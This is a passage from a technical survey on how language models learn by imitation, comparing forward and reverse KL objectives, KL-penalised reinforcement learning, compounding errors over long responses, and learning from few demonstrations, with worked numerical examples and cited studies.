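*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) treats every language model as misspecified, so that training moves it toward the closest available distribution in forward KL. Strictly speaking this must be right, since no parameter setting reproduces human writing exactly. But how much the direction of the divergence matters depends on the size and form of the mismatch. A transformer sees its whole prefix, so it doesn't share the restricted learner's handicap. It could have a similar one in practice if, for example, it committed to one of two incompatible designs early in a long program and then failed to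 work out which one later lines had to follow.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) finds that, before training is finished, minimising the reverse KL can move probability onto a subset of the target's modes within a few gradient steps, even when the model can represent the target fully. The next table shows how this happens for a learner that writes too much AB and too little BB. It applies one gradient step of size 1 to the learner's logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities.

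| | AA | BB | AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| Learner before the step | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| After one step on the forward KL | 59% | 16% | 25% |
| After one step on the reverse KL | 78% | 10% | 12% |

The reverse step removes most of the unwanted AB but moves nearly all of that probability to AA, which was already too common, because each response's gradient is multiplied by the learner's own probability of writing it. A rare response such as BB therefore gains probability slowly. With enough more steps, both learners would reach the demonstrator's distribution. If training stops early, the forward-KL learner still writes AB fairly often, and the reverse-KL learner writes AA much more often than the demonstrator does.

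When data is finite, fine-tuning with a forward-KL loss can reduce the variety of a model's outputs. The loss measures the divergence from the collected demonstrations, and a prompt often has only one. A flexible learner that minimises the loss will then always write that one answer, even if the demonstrator would have written a different one half the time.

The reverse KL can't be computed directly from a finite set of demonstrations, because it requires the demonstrator's probability for whatever the learner writes. Ke and colleagues note that the forward KL is the only divergence in their comparison that they can measure directly. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL partly because only samples from the demonstrator are available.

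### From a divergence to a behaviour

Aboulalaâ's account of sampling is a typical example of explaining a model's behaviour by the direction of the divergence. A model gives some probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and Aboulalaâ supposes that the implausible ones together get about 3% at each step. A 500-token sample would then almost certainly contain at least one implausible token. Aboulalaâ attributes this weakness to the mass-covering property of the training objective.

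The arithmetic is right, but the direction of the divergence explains little of it. The softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, gives every token positive probability, and a model trained on the reverse KL would use it too. The forward KL also penalizes the 3%. If the demonstrator never writes those tokens, they add 0.03 nats to the loss at each position and about 15 nats over the response, which puts considerable pressure on the model to remove them. A model that keeps them has failed to fit the demonstrator, through limited capacity or incomplete training. Aboulalaâ comes close to this view elsewhere, describing the exclusion of unlikely tokens as a correction for misspecification.

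Sun also argues from the direction of the divergence that mass-covering objectives suit closed-ended tasks. The argument has some merit. A closed-ended task, such as a question with one correct answer, has few acceptable responses, so there should be few modes for a weak learner to blur together. When an open-ended task has many acceptable responses, a learner that tries to cover them all may also give probability to poor responses that lie between them.

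However, the conclusion depends on what the learner can do as well as on the task. If the learner can represent the demonstrator, the two directions have the same optimum on either kind of task. If it can't, a closed-ended task may go badly too. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph task, only one path is correct, but if the learner can't work out which, it minimises its next-token loss by spreading its probability evenly over all the paths. And in creative writing, where people want variety, one might well choose a mass-covering objective for the same property that is a drawback in Sun's argument.

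The same reasoning can also predict the wrong result. Lambert points out that it would naively lead us to expect supervised fine-tuning to cause less forgetting of old abilities than reinforcement learning, but it causes more.

To attribute a behaviour to the direction of the divergence, a researcher would have to show that the learner falls short of the demonstrator, that the demonstrator doesn't behave the same way, and that changing the direction alone changes the result. The last is especially hard to show for text, because the forward KL between responses compares next-token choices on the demonstrator's prefixes, while the reverse KL compares them on the learner's. Changing the direction for whole responses therefore also changes the prefixes used in training.

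### Demonstrators who go either way

The best evidence for the usual contrast comes from control problems in which researchers deliberately restricted the learner. Ke and colleagues consider a demonstrator who passes a tree sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Their learner draws its steering from a bell curve of fixed width, so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising squared distance. The learner therefore averages the two routes and drives into the tree. They argue that a learner should pick one route when either would do, and that minimising the reverse KL makes it do so.

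The first test was a problem with a single decision and three actions, a, b and c. The expert chose a and b equally often and never chose c. The learner could choose among three policies: always a, always b, or a random policy that took a and b with equal small probabilities and c the rest of the time. The forward KL is infinite for both single-action policies because each omits an action the expert sometimes chooses, so minimizing it selects the random policy even if that policy takes c nearly every time. Minimizing the reverse KL selected a single-action policy, except when the random policy's noise setting was high. Results for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, fell in between.

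The other test used a three-by-three grid with an undesirable square in the centre, which the expert sometimes passed on one side and sometimes on the other. The policy with the lowest reverse KL divergence went around one side, while those with the lowest forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences headed for the centre. Poor optimisation cannot explain this result, because Ke and colleagues enumerated the available policies and computed each one's divergences exactly. Training continuously adjustable policies by gradient steps gave the same pattern.

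These experiments show that the direction of the divergence can determine whether a restricted learner is safe, but not how restricted a language model is. A model choosing between "left" and "right" can give each a probability of one half, and there is no intermediate word it could produce instead.

Ke and colleagues also ran larger simulations of robot movement, but those don't test the claim about multiple modes, because the demonstrations had only one mode and the forward KL wasn't included. The demonstrations came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and they compared the reverse KL with Jensen–Shannon. The reverse KL reached higher rewards on three of the six tasks and similar rewards on the other three. Both methods also received a small share of the true reward to help them converge.

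### Separating direction from visited states

The adversarial methods that outperform behaviour cloning in robotics differ from it in two ways. They match visited states, and they use divergences that are more mode-seeking than the forward KL. Ghasemipour and colleagues designed their experiments to find out which difference mattered more.

AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) minimises the reverse KL between the learner's and the demonstrator's distributions over state-action pairs. Ghasemipour and colleagues changed its reward function to produce FAIRL, which minimises the forward KL between the same distributions. FAIRL uses the same direction as behaviour cloning but also matches states, so comparing the two tests the effect of matching states. Comparing FAIRL with AIRL, which also matches states, tests the effect of the direction.

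They trained each method on four simulated walking and running tasks with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations, using three random seeds. The next table gives average rewards with four demonstrations when the learner always took its most likely action.

| Method | Direction | Matches visited states | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Forward | No | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
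| FAIRL | Forward | Yes | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| AIRL | Reverse | Yes | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |

Matching visited states made a far larger difference than changing the direction of the divergence. On Ant, it raised the reward from 82 to 6,607 with the direction unchanged, and behaviour cloning remained far behind even with 32 demonstrations.

The limited evidence on direction leans slightly against the idea that mode-seeking helps. When the learners sampled their actions instead of taking the most likely one, FAIRL had the higher average in all twelve combinations of task and number of demonstrations. But Ghasemipour and colleagues caution that either method can beat the other with enough tuning, and they treat the question of direction as open. Their demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning, and they say a proper test would need demonstrators with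 several modes of behaviour.

The result doesn't carry over directly to text. A robot learner gains from matching states because it has to act in the simulator and see which states its actions lead to. For text, the counterpart of FAIRL is only ordinary fine-tuning with different token weights, so it would provide none of the experience that produced the gains in these simulations.

### Concentrated optima in reinforcement learning

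The labels can also mislead in reinforcement learning, where the KL usually appears as a penalty. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence between the learner and a reference model, often the model from before this stage. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculated the optimum for forward-KL and reverse-KL penalties and found that both can be highly concentrated, even though the labels suggest that a forward-KL penalty will preserve variety and a reverse-KL penalty will destroy it.

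With R(y) for the reward and ref(y) for the reference model's probability, the optimum under a reverse-KL penalty is proportional to

ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

and under a forward-KL penalty it is

β ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the reference model writes AA and BB half the time each, and the reward is 1 for AA and 0.9 for BB. The formulas give the following shares for BB.

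| β | BB under a reverse-KL penalty | BB under a forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | effectively 0 | 0.5% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common, and at that setting BB almost disappears under either penalty, even though it is nearly as good as AA. The direction still affects how quickly BB's share falls as β shrinks, which is exponentially in 1/β under the reverse penalty but only roughly in proportion to β under the forward one.

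When two responses earn the same reward, both formulas keep the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model. If the reference model produces AA fifteen times as often as BB and both are correct, the optimal policy does too, for any β.

A forward-KL penalty also differs from a forward-KL objective. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of a reward with a forward-KL penalty is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL toward any fixed target, so results about fitting by forward KL need not apply. Minimising the forward KL toward the reward-weighted optimum would be supervised fine-tuning on samples from that optimum, which they suggest can be approximated by fine-tuning on filtered, high-scoring responses.

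In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, was rewarded for writing either "1" or "2" in the right format. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the original model favoured. According to the formula, the optimum keeps the original ratio between the two answers, which explains why "2" never caught up but not why it vanished. Random drift during training probably contributed to that. When the rewards of correct but improbable answers were raised so that all correct answers became equally likely at the optimum, many runs learned to produce both. This change improved variety with either direction of the penalty.

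*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when limited capacity keeps a model from reaching the ideal distribution, a small β pushes training toward policies that are nearly always correct but have lost their variety. The learner that cannot condition on its first token behaves this way. In this example, it starts from an even split over the four responses, with a reward of 1 for AA or BB, 0 otherwise, and a reverse-KL penalty. An unrestricted learner would approach half AA and half BB as β fell. The restricted learner stays at the even split while β is above 0.5, and at β = 0.25 its best policy writes the same correct response about 96% of the time.

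*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared penalties on a small problem with several correct answers, using exact computation to remove sampling noise. It tested forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon and entropy penalties at a range of strengths, as well as its own method, CoKL, which aims to preserve the reference model's distribution over correct answers. CoKL kept more of the correct answers in use at high accuracy. With the other penalties, including both directions of KL, the model either lost accuracy or moved further from the reference model's mix of correct answers.

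## Whether errors compound over a long response

Under teacher forcing, the learner trains only on prefixes written by the demonstrator, but in use it continues prefixes it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. They worry that it makes errors compound, because one mistake can lead the learner to a prefix unlike any it trained on, where it is more likely to make another. In the worst case, the damage grows with the square of the response's length. This can occur, but it assumes that the error rate per token stays the same as responses get longer, and training on whole responses gives some reason to expect otherwise.

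### The quadratic bound

The classic result comes from robotics, where papers usually call the demonstrator the expert. Suppose each of T steps has a cost between 0 and 1, and in states the expert visits, the learner departs from the expert's action with average probability ε. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the learner's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the theorem and points out that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

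If a learner has an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps and its first mistake ruins that step and every later one, it loses step t with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which adds up to about 37 lost steps on average. If each mistake ruins only its own step and the error rate stays at 0.01 afterward, the learner loses one step on average. The bound T²ε is 100 here, which is uninformative because there are only 100 steps to lose. The quadratic growth is clearer when ε is 0.0001. A learner that can't recover then loses about 0.5 steps out of 100 and 2.0 out of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the loss.

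Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the learner predicts a sequence from its own previous output. The sequence is made up of two symbols, and each symbol determines the next. After a slip, the learner stays wrong until a second slip happens to correct it. For the same 1% error rate and 100 steps, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 mistakes.

How much a mistake matters depends on how easily the expert could recover from it. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. Ross and colleagues prove that the learner's extra cost is then at most uTε. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to length. If some mistakes can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the bound can again reach T²ε.

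In this second bound, however, ε is the error rate in the states that the learner visits. Ordinary training neither measures nor controls this rate. An expert driver can steer back from the edge of the road, but a learner that has only seen driving in the middle of the lane may not be able to. The figure of one lost step therefore holds only if mistakes can be repaired and the learner performs as well after a mistake as before it.

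### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to reduce the error rate in the learner's own states. It starts by training a learner on ordinary demonstrations. The learner then acts, and the expert labels every state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to the dataset, trains a new learner on everything collected, and repeats. At the end it returns whichever learner did best in validation. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions itself, because a poor learner would otherwise spend its time in states that a better one would never reach.

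With unlimited data in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the learners has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy over all the states the learners visited. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert, and it outperformed earlier methods on both.

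For text, the expert would have to supply the next token at every point in a response, even though the learner may have started it badly. People can hardly do this at scale, but a teacher model can, and on-policy distillation relies on a teacher model to do it.

### What the logarithmic loss estimates

Foster and colleagues argue that the quadratic bound, which they do not dispute, is the wrong way to judge a learner trained with the logarithmic loss. The usual analysis bounds the learner's error rate per step from the number of demonstrations, then multiplies by the trajectory length and the total reward at stake to bound the lost reward. Neither part of this analysis can be improved in general, but going through the error rate per step discards information. The logarithmic loss fits the learner's distribution over whole trajectories to the demonstrator's, so Foster and colleagues bound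 the distance between the two distributions directly.

They measure it with the squared Hellinger distance:

D²(p, q) = Σ [√p(y) − √q(y)]²

The squared Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no response in common. For the AA/BB demonstrator, it is 0.10 for the learner that repeats its first token 90% of the time, and 0.59 for the learner that always writes AA. The forward KL is less suitable here because a finite sample can't rule out that the demonstrator occasionally writes something to which the learner gives almost no probability. A sample therefore can't guarantee a small KL without further assumptions. It can guarantee a small Hellinger distance, because a rare response adds little to that distance however badly the learner predicts it.

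Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. After training on n independent demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D²(p, q) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ at 0.01, the bound is 0.0037. The length of the responses does not appear in it.

A real network's settings vary continuously, so Foster and colleagues extend the result by counting only settings that differ by more than a small tolerance. For a model that is linear in d parameters, the bound becomes roughly d/n. A large language model has far more parameters than developers have demonstrations, so this kind of count would give no useful guarantee. The result is much more useful for understanding how error depends on length than for predicting how large the error will be.

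### From distance to lost reward

Let R be the largest total reward that a response can earn. If the expert is deterministic, always giving the same response to the same prompt, then

expert's average reward − learner's average reward ≤ 4R × D²(p, q)

Foster and colleagues combine this with the previous bound to show that the shortfall is at most 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n. In the numerical example, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, the learner is correct at most 1.5 percentage points less often than the expert, whether responses have 100 tokens or 100,000. If every token can earn a reward of 1, then R equals the length, and the bound grows in proportion to the length rather than to its square.

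The proof uses the probability that two policies disagree at least once along a trajectory. If they never disagree, they produce the same trajectory and earn the same reward. If they do, their rewards differ by at most R, so the shortfall is at most R times this probability. The probability is the same whichever policy generates the trajectory, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. The proof can therefore switch from the learner's prefixes to the demonstrator's without loosening the bound, whereas the older argument gains a factor of the length at this step. When the demonstrator is deterministic, the probability of a disagreement is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance.

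This argument fails when the expert is random, because two of its responses to the same prompt can differ. The AA/BB demonstrator's responses differ half the time. Foster and colleagues instead use a quantity σ², which measures how much the reward depends on the expert's random choices. It is the sum over steps of the average squared change in expected reward when the expert makes its choice. If AA and BB are equally good answers, σ² is zero. If only AA is correct, the first token determines the reward, so the expected reward moves from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, and σ² is 0.25.

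Under the expert, these differences average to zero, with total variance σ². The learner's shortfall is the average of the same differences under the learner. An inequality for the Hellinger distance limits how far an average can move when one distribution replaces the other, and after some work to control extreme trajectories this gives a shortfall of at most about

√(6σ² × D²(p, q)) + R × D²(p, q)

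leaving out a logarithmic factor in the second term. When σ² is not zero, the first term shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many. Estimating any proportion from a sample has the same limit. If only AA is correct, the learner must learn from the data how often the demonstrator writes A first, and with 10,000 demonstrations of that one prompt the typical error is still half a percentage point.

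σ² is never larger than R². For a single reward at the end of a response, the bound for random experts therefore also has no explicit dependence on length. When every token earns a reward, it can require a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case, including methods that consult the expert during training.

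### Error per token and error per response

These guarantees are consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which a 1% error rate spoiled 37 steps out of 100, because they bound the error over the whole response, while the arithmetic fixes the error rate per token. A learner with a 1% chance of error at each token deviates somewhere in 63% of 100-token responses, and its squared Hellinger distance from a deterministic expert is 0.79. The guarantee implies that, given enough demonstrations, training would not produce such a learner. If the chance of an error anywhere in the response is at most 1.5%, the average error rate per token can be at most about 0.015% at 100 tokens and a hundredth of that at 10,000.

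The error rate per token can fall like this because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a longer demonstration supplies more examples of the same skill. If the learner had separate parameters for each step, each set would be trained on only one token per demonstration, and the number of policies to choose between would grow exponentially with length. The next table gives the resulting growth in the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total shortfall below a fixed level.

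| Reward | Deterministic expert, shared parameters | Deterministic expert, separate parameters | Random expert, shared parameters, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole response | No growth | Proportional to length | No growth |
| One for each token | Proportional to length | Square of length | Square of length |

DAgger can improve on the results in the column for separate parameters when mistakes are easy to repair. With shared parameters, Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on ordinary training for every set of policies, though DAgger can still help in particular cases. In one of their constructions, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but a wrong first action is easy to correct with the second. A learner that can query the expert needs a handful of episodes to learn the correction, while one that sees only demonstrations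 has to learn the difficult first action.

The effect of length on optimisation error also depends on the units used to measure that error. Foster and colleagues find that length multiplies the error under a loss that counts wrong actions, but not under the logarithmic loss. However, they define the error as an average per step for the counting loss and as a sum over the trajectory for the logarithmic loss. If a learner trained with the logarithmic loss stops 0.01 nats per token short of the optimum, it is 1 nat short at 100 tokens and 10 nats short at 1,000, so its guarantee also weakens with length.

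### Experiments on length

Foster and colleagues tested these predictions with neural networks as experts. Each learner had the same architecture as its expert but started from random weights, so it could represent the expert exactly. They scaled the rewards so that the total possible reward did not depend on length.

In experiments on a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider, the learner's shortfall hardly changed as trajectory length varied from 50 to 500 steps. In BeamRider it shrank slightly with length, perhaps because longer trajectories contain more data. In a simple driving game, it grew a little as trajectories got longer.

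The language task used strings of three kinds of brackets. A small transformer learned to complete a string with a given number of symbols so that every bracket closed in the right order, and a second transformer learned from its completions. This time the shortfall clearly increased with length. Foster and colleagues explain that longer strings make the task harder, so the learner has to find a more complicated policy. They support this by showing that a rough measure of the expert network's complexity, based on the size of its weights, also rose with length.

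That explanation is compatible with the theory, since the bound depends on the complexity of the set of policies. But their only experiment on text still did not show performance independent of length. Many real tasks, like the bracket task, get harder as they get longer. A proof of 10,000 tokens is usually harder than one of 100.

### When the learner cannot represent the demonstrator

The results so far assume that the set of policies includes the demonstrator's. When it doesn't, the error can again depend on the length of the response. Rohatgi and colleagues compare the policy that training selects with the best policy in the set, measuring each by its squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator's. Under the ordinary next-token loss, the ratio of the first distance to the second can grow in proportion to length, even with unlimited data.

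In a variant of the running example, the demonstrator writes a run of A's 99% of the time and a run of B's 1% of the time. Training can produce only two learners. Both give the first token the right probabilities. The first learner continues a run of A's perfectly, but after a B it gives the next B a probability of only 0.1. The second continues either run with probability 0.98 at each token.

| Length | Learner | Forward KL | Squared Hellinger distance |
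|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | Fails only on runs of B | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 10 tokens | Slips 2% of the time everywhere | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 100 tokens | Fails only on runs of B | 2.28 | 0.02 |
| 100 tokens | Slips 2% of the time everywhere | 2.00 | 1.26 |

Minimizing the next-token loss selects the second learner at both lengths, because it has the lower forward KL. At 100 tokens, that learner completes a run without an error only 14% of the time. The first learner is right on all the runs of A, which make up 99% of the demonstrator's responses. It has a higher loss because the logarithmic loss penalizes it again at every token of a response that it has already got wrong. The selected learner's squared Hellinger distance is about 9 times the smallest available at 10 tokens and 63 times at 100.

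Rohatgi and colleagues show that this ratio is at most roughly the response length times log W, where W is the largest factor by which the demonstrator's probability for a token can exceed the learner's. The bound also includes a factor that depends on the desired confidence in the result. If W is unlimited, the ratio can be infinite. In distillation, where the teacher's probabilities are available, mixing a little of the teacher's probability into the learner's before taking the logarithm removes the dependence on W but not on length.

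Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any method that adds up separate losses for each token, the ratio can be at least proportional to length. The result also covers some interactive methods, but it has limited practical importance. It concerns learners with separate parameters at each step, and in the construction the best available learner has a squared Hellinger distance of 2 to the power of minus the length. At 100 tokens, multiplying that by 100 still leaves a negligible error. The evidence against the ordinary logarithmic loss is stronger, because the ratio for that loss also grows with length when the best learner's error is of ordinary size.

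A method that scores whole responses can keep the ratio constant. The ρ-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues take from statistics, compares each candidate learner with every other. For each demonstration, it converts the ratio of the two learners' probabilities into a score between −1 and 1. It then picks the candidate that does best in its worst comparison. Because no response can count for more than 1, a few badly predicted ones cannot outweigh the rest. In the 100-token example, each run of A scores 0.46 in favour of the first learner, and each run of B scores almost 1 in favour of the second. Runs of A are 99 times as common, so the estimator picks the first learner.

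Searching over all pairs of candidates is impractical for a neural network, and a fast substitute may not exist. Rohatgi and colleagues study simple models that are linear in fixed features. They assume, as cryptographers commonly do, that it is hard to learn parities (whether a sum of bits is odd or even) from noisy data. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can make the ratio grow much more slowly than every power of the length. The result doesn't rule out an algorithm whose ratio grows with the square root of the length, and the proof doesn't apply when the learner can see the demonstrator's probabilities. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they also give an algorithm that learns the response in chunks of K tokens and divides the ratio by K, but the computation it requires rises steeply with K.

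### A claim of quadratic divergence

In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about students that learn to reason from a teacher's responses. They assume that the total variation distance between the teacher's and the student's choices at each step, averaged over the teacher's prefixes, is at most ε. They conclude that, in the worst case, the total variation distance between whole responses grows with the square of the response length.

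A standard argument shows that the total variation distance between the teacher's and student's responses grows at most in proportion to length. It uses three cases: the teacher's prefix followed by the teacher's next step, the teacher's prefix followed by the student's next step, and the student's prefix followed by the student's next step. The first two differ only in the last step, so the distance between them is at most ε. The last two use the same rule for the last step, so they are no further apart than their prefixes. Each step adds at most ε, so the distance after T steps is at most Tε. With ε at 0.001 and 100 steps, that bound is 0.1. The quadratic expression T²ε would be 10, although total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

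Wang and colleagues instead average each step's distance over the student's prefixes. Their assumption doesn't directly bound the distance there, and they let it rise to its maximum after an early mistake. This can give a valid but loose upper bound. They later restate the quadratic rate as a lower bound, which the linear bound rules out for long responses.

The bound grows with the square of the response length T only when the cost is summed over steps. By step t, the distance between the distributions is at most tε, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most ε(1 + 2 + … + T), or about 5 out of 100 in this example. This is Ross and Bagnell's result with a slightly better constant. If the response as a whole gets one score, total variation distance limits the shortfall on that score, so the linear bound applies to a mathematics problem marked only on its final answer.

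Wang and colleagues also measured a four-billion-parameter student that had already trained on a teacher's responses. They compared its next-token distributions after its own prefixes with those after the teacher's prefixes, and the divergence grew with length. This shows that the student's responses and the teacher's drift apart, but not how much of the drift consists of mistakes, because any two different texts lead to different predictions, even when both are correct. For example, an exact copy of the AA/BB demonstrator predicts A after an A and B after a B.

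### Evidence from language models

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) analysed text generation as imitation learning at a time when repetition and incoherence were common faults. It reported that exposure bias causes errors to accumulate, that this accumulation makes generated text worse, and that perplexity fails to capture it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and averaging can hide the effect of length. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99, its perplexity is 1.01 at any length, but its chance of a flawless response falls from 37% at 100 tokens to 0.004% at 1,000. The loss summed over the response does reflect this change, rising from 1 nat to 10.

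*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to calculate task length from per-step accuracy. If every step succeeds with probability p and the model never corrects itself, the longest task it completes at least half the time has about log 0.5 / log p steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A small gain in per-step accuracy can therefore multiply the length of the tasks a model can finish.

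They then tested whether accuracy stays constant. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

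The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, which is the effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

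This is direct evidence that a model's mistakes can cause further mistakes, but a model that matched its demonstrators perfectly could show the same effect. Suppose that 90% of the people who wrote the training data make errors 1% of the time and the other 10% make them 20% of the time. A perfect copy of this mixture starts with an error rate of 2.9%. After one error, the writer is much more likely to be one of the careless ones, so the copy's error rate rises to 14%. Sinha and colleagues suggest a similar cause, that models learn to produce the most likely continuation of their context, even when that context is full of errors. If so, more accurate imitation would not remove the effect and might strengthen it.

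Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason at length before each answer, showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Their context also excludes their reasoning from previous turns, and the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected did not refer to earlier answers. Removing the history from the context of models without thinking also reduced the effect, so the difference may come more from what is in the context than from how the model was trained.

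Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could carry out in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5, the best model they tested, managed 2,176. Without self-correction, that would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per addition. The actual rate may have been higher, since a model that reasons before answering can correct its mistakes. Generating text one token at a time did not prevent the model from completing a long chain of dependent steps. The task is artificial, and each step has only one correct answer, whereas a real agent can choose among many acceptable actions. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, including simulated household tasks and online shopping.

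## When there are few demonstrations

The guarantees for long responses weaken as the number of demonstrations falls. Training lowers the average loss on the available demonstrations, and when there are few, the model that fits them best may differ greatly from the demonstrator. Pretraining and early stopping reduce this problem, but researchers disagree about how much remains, and especially about whether fine-tuning makes a model's output too uniform.

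### The best fit to a sample

The equivalence with trajectory matching concerns the population loss, an average over everything the demonstrator might write. Training minimises the same average over the collected responses:

training loss = −Σ p̂(y) log q(y)

where p̂(y) is the share of the collected responses to the prompt that are y. By the same algebra as before, an unrestricted learner fits best by copying p̂, which for a prompt with a single demonstration means always repeating it. The mass-covering tendency of the forward KL is no help here, because the sample contains only one response to cover.

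Suppose the AA/BB demonstrator answers a prompt three times. A quarter of the time, all three answers are the same, and the best-fitting learner never gives the other answer, so its forward KL to the demonstrator is infinite. Otherwise the answers split two to one, the learner copies that split, and the forward KL is only 0.06. The average forward KL over all possible samples is therefore infinite. It stays infinite even with a hundred demonstrations, although the chance that all hundred answers are the same is negligible. The Hellinger distance, which Foster and colleagues use, avoids this problem.

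### What fills in the missing responses

Real learners share parameters between prompts. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 different prompts with one demonstration each, and the demonstrator answered AA or BB at random. A learner with separate parameters for each prompt memorises all 1,000 answers, while one that cannot tell the prompts apart learns a nearly even split from about 500 examples of each answer, typically within 1.6 percentage points of 50%. A large transformer can tell the prompts apart, and memorising the answers lowers its training loss from 0.69 to 0. But neural networks tend to learn common patterns before individual exceptions, so stopping training early leaves the model closer to the even split.

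The pretrained model also matters, because training moves the learner away from it only gradually. Suppose the pretrained model chooses AA 60% of the time and BB 40%, and training repeats a single demonstration, AA, with gradient steps of size 1 on the two logits. BB's share falls to 23% after one step, 4.5% after ten and 0.1% after about 500. The forward KL stays finite because BB's share never reaches zero, but it rises from 0.02 to 0.88 over the first ten steps.

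In this example, the pretrained model was already close to the demonstrator. Usually it starts much further away, perhaps because it does not yet answer in the right format, and training brings it closer before it begins to overfit. Developers look for the point where overfitting begins by measuring the held-out loss, the average loss on demonstrations they keep out of training.

### How much the sample leaves out

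The Good–Turing estimate uses a sample of demonstrations to approximate the chance that the next response will be one the sample doesn't contain. It is the number of responses that appear exactly once, divided by the size of the sample. It works because each demonstration can be treated as if it were drawn after all the others. Its response would then be new only if it appears nowhere else in the sample, so the share of such demonstrations estimates the chance that the next response will be new. If 20 of 100 demonstrations have responses that appear only once, that chance is about 20%.

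With very small samples, the estimate is unreliable for any single prompt. If three AA/BB demonstrations are all alike, the estimate is zero, but the true unseen probability is one half. If they split two to one, the estimate is one third, but the true probability is zero. Averaged over many such prompts, the estimate is one quarter, which equals the average unseen probability for samples of two.

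In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) use unseen probability to work out how well any learner can imitate. They consider a demonstrator that moves among a fixed number of states and a learner that starts with no knowledge and treats every state at every step separately. If the demonstrator is deterministic, the learner can copy it perfectly in each state that appears in the data, so all its errors come from the other states.

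If the demonstrator reaches a state with probability m at a given step, that state is missing at that step from all N demonstrations with probability (1 − m)ᴺ. The state therefore adds m(1 − m)ᴺ, on average, to the probability that the demonstrator reaches a state not seen at that step in the demonstrations. This amount is never more than about 0.37/N, because common states are almost never missing and rare states add little when they are. With 1,000 states and 100,000 demonstrations, the average probability of reaching an unseen state is below 0.4% at any step. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the reward lost over H steps is at most on the order of the number of states times H²/N, and that no method can do better in the worst case, even by querying the demonstrator.

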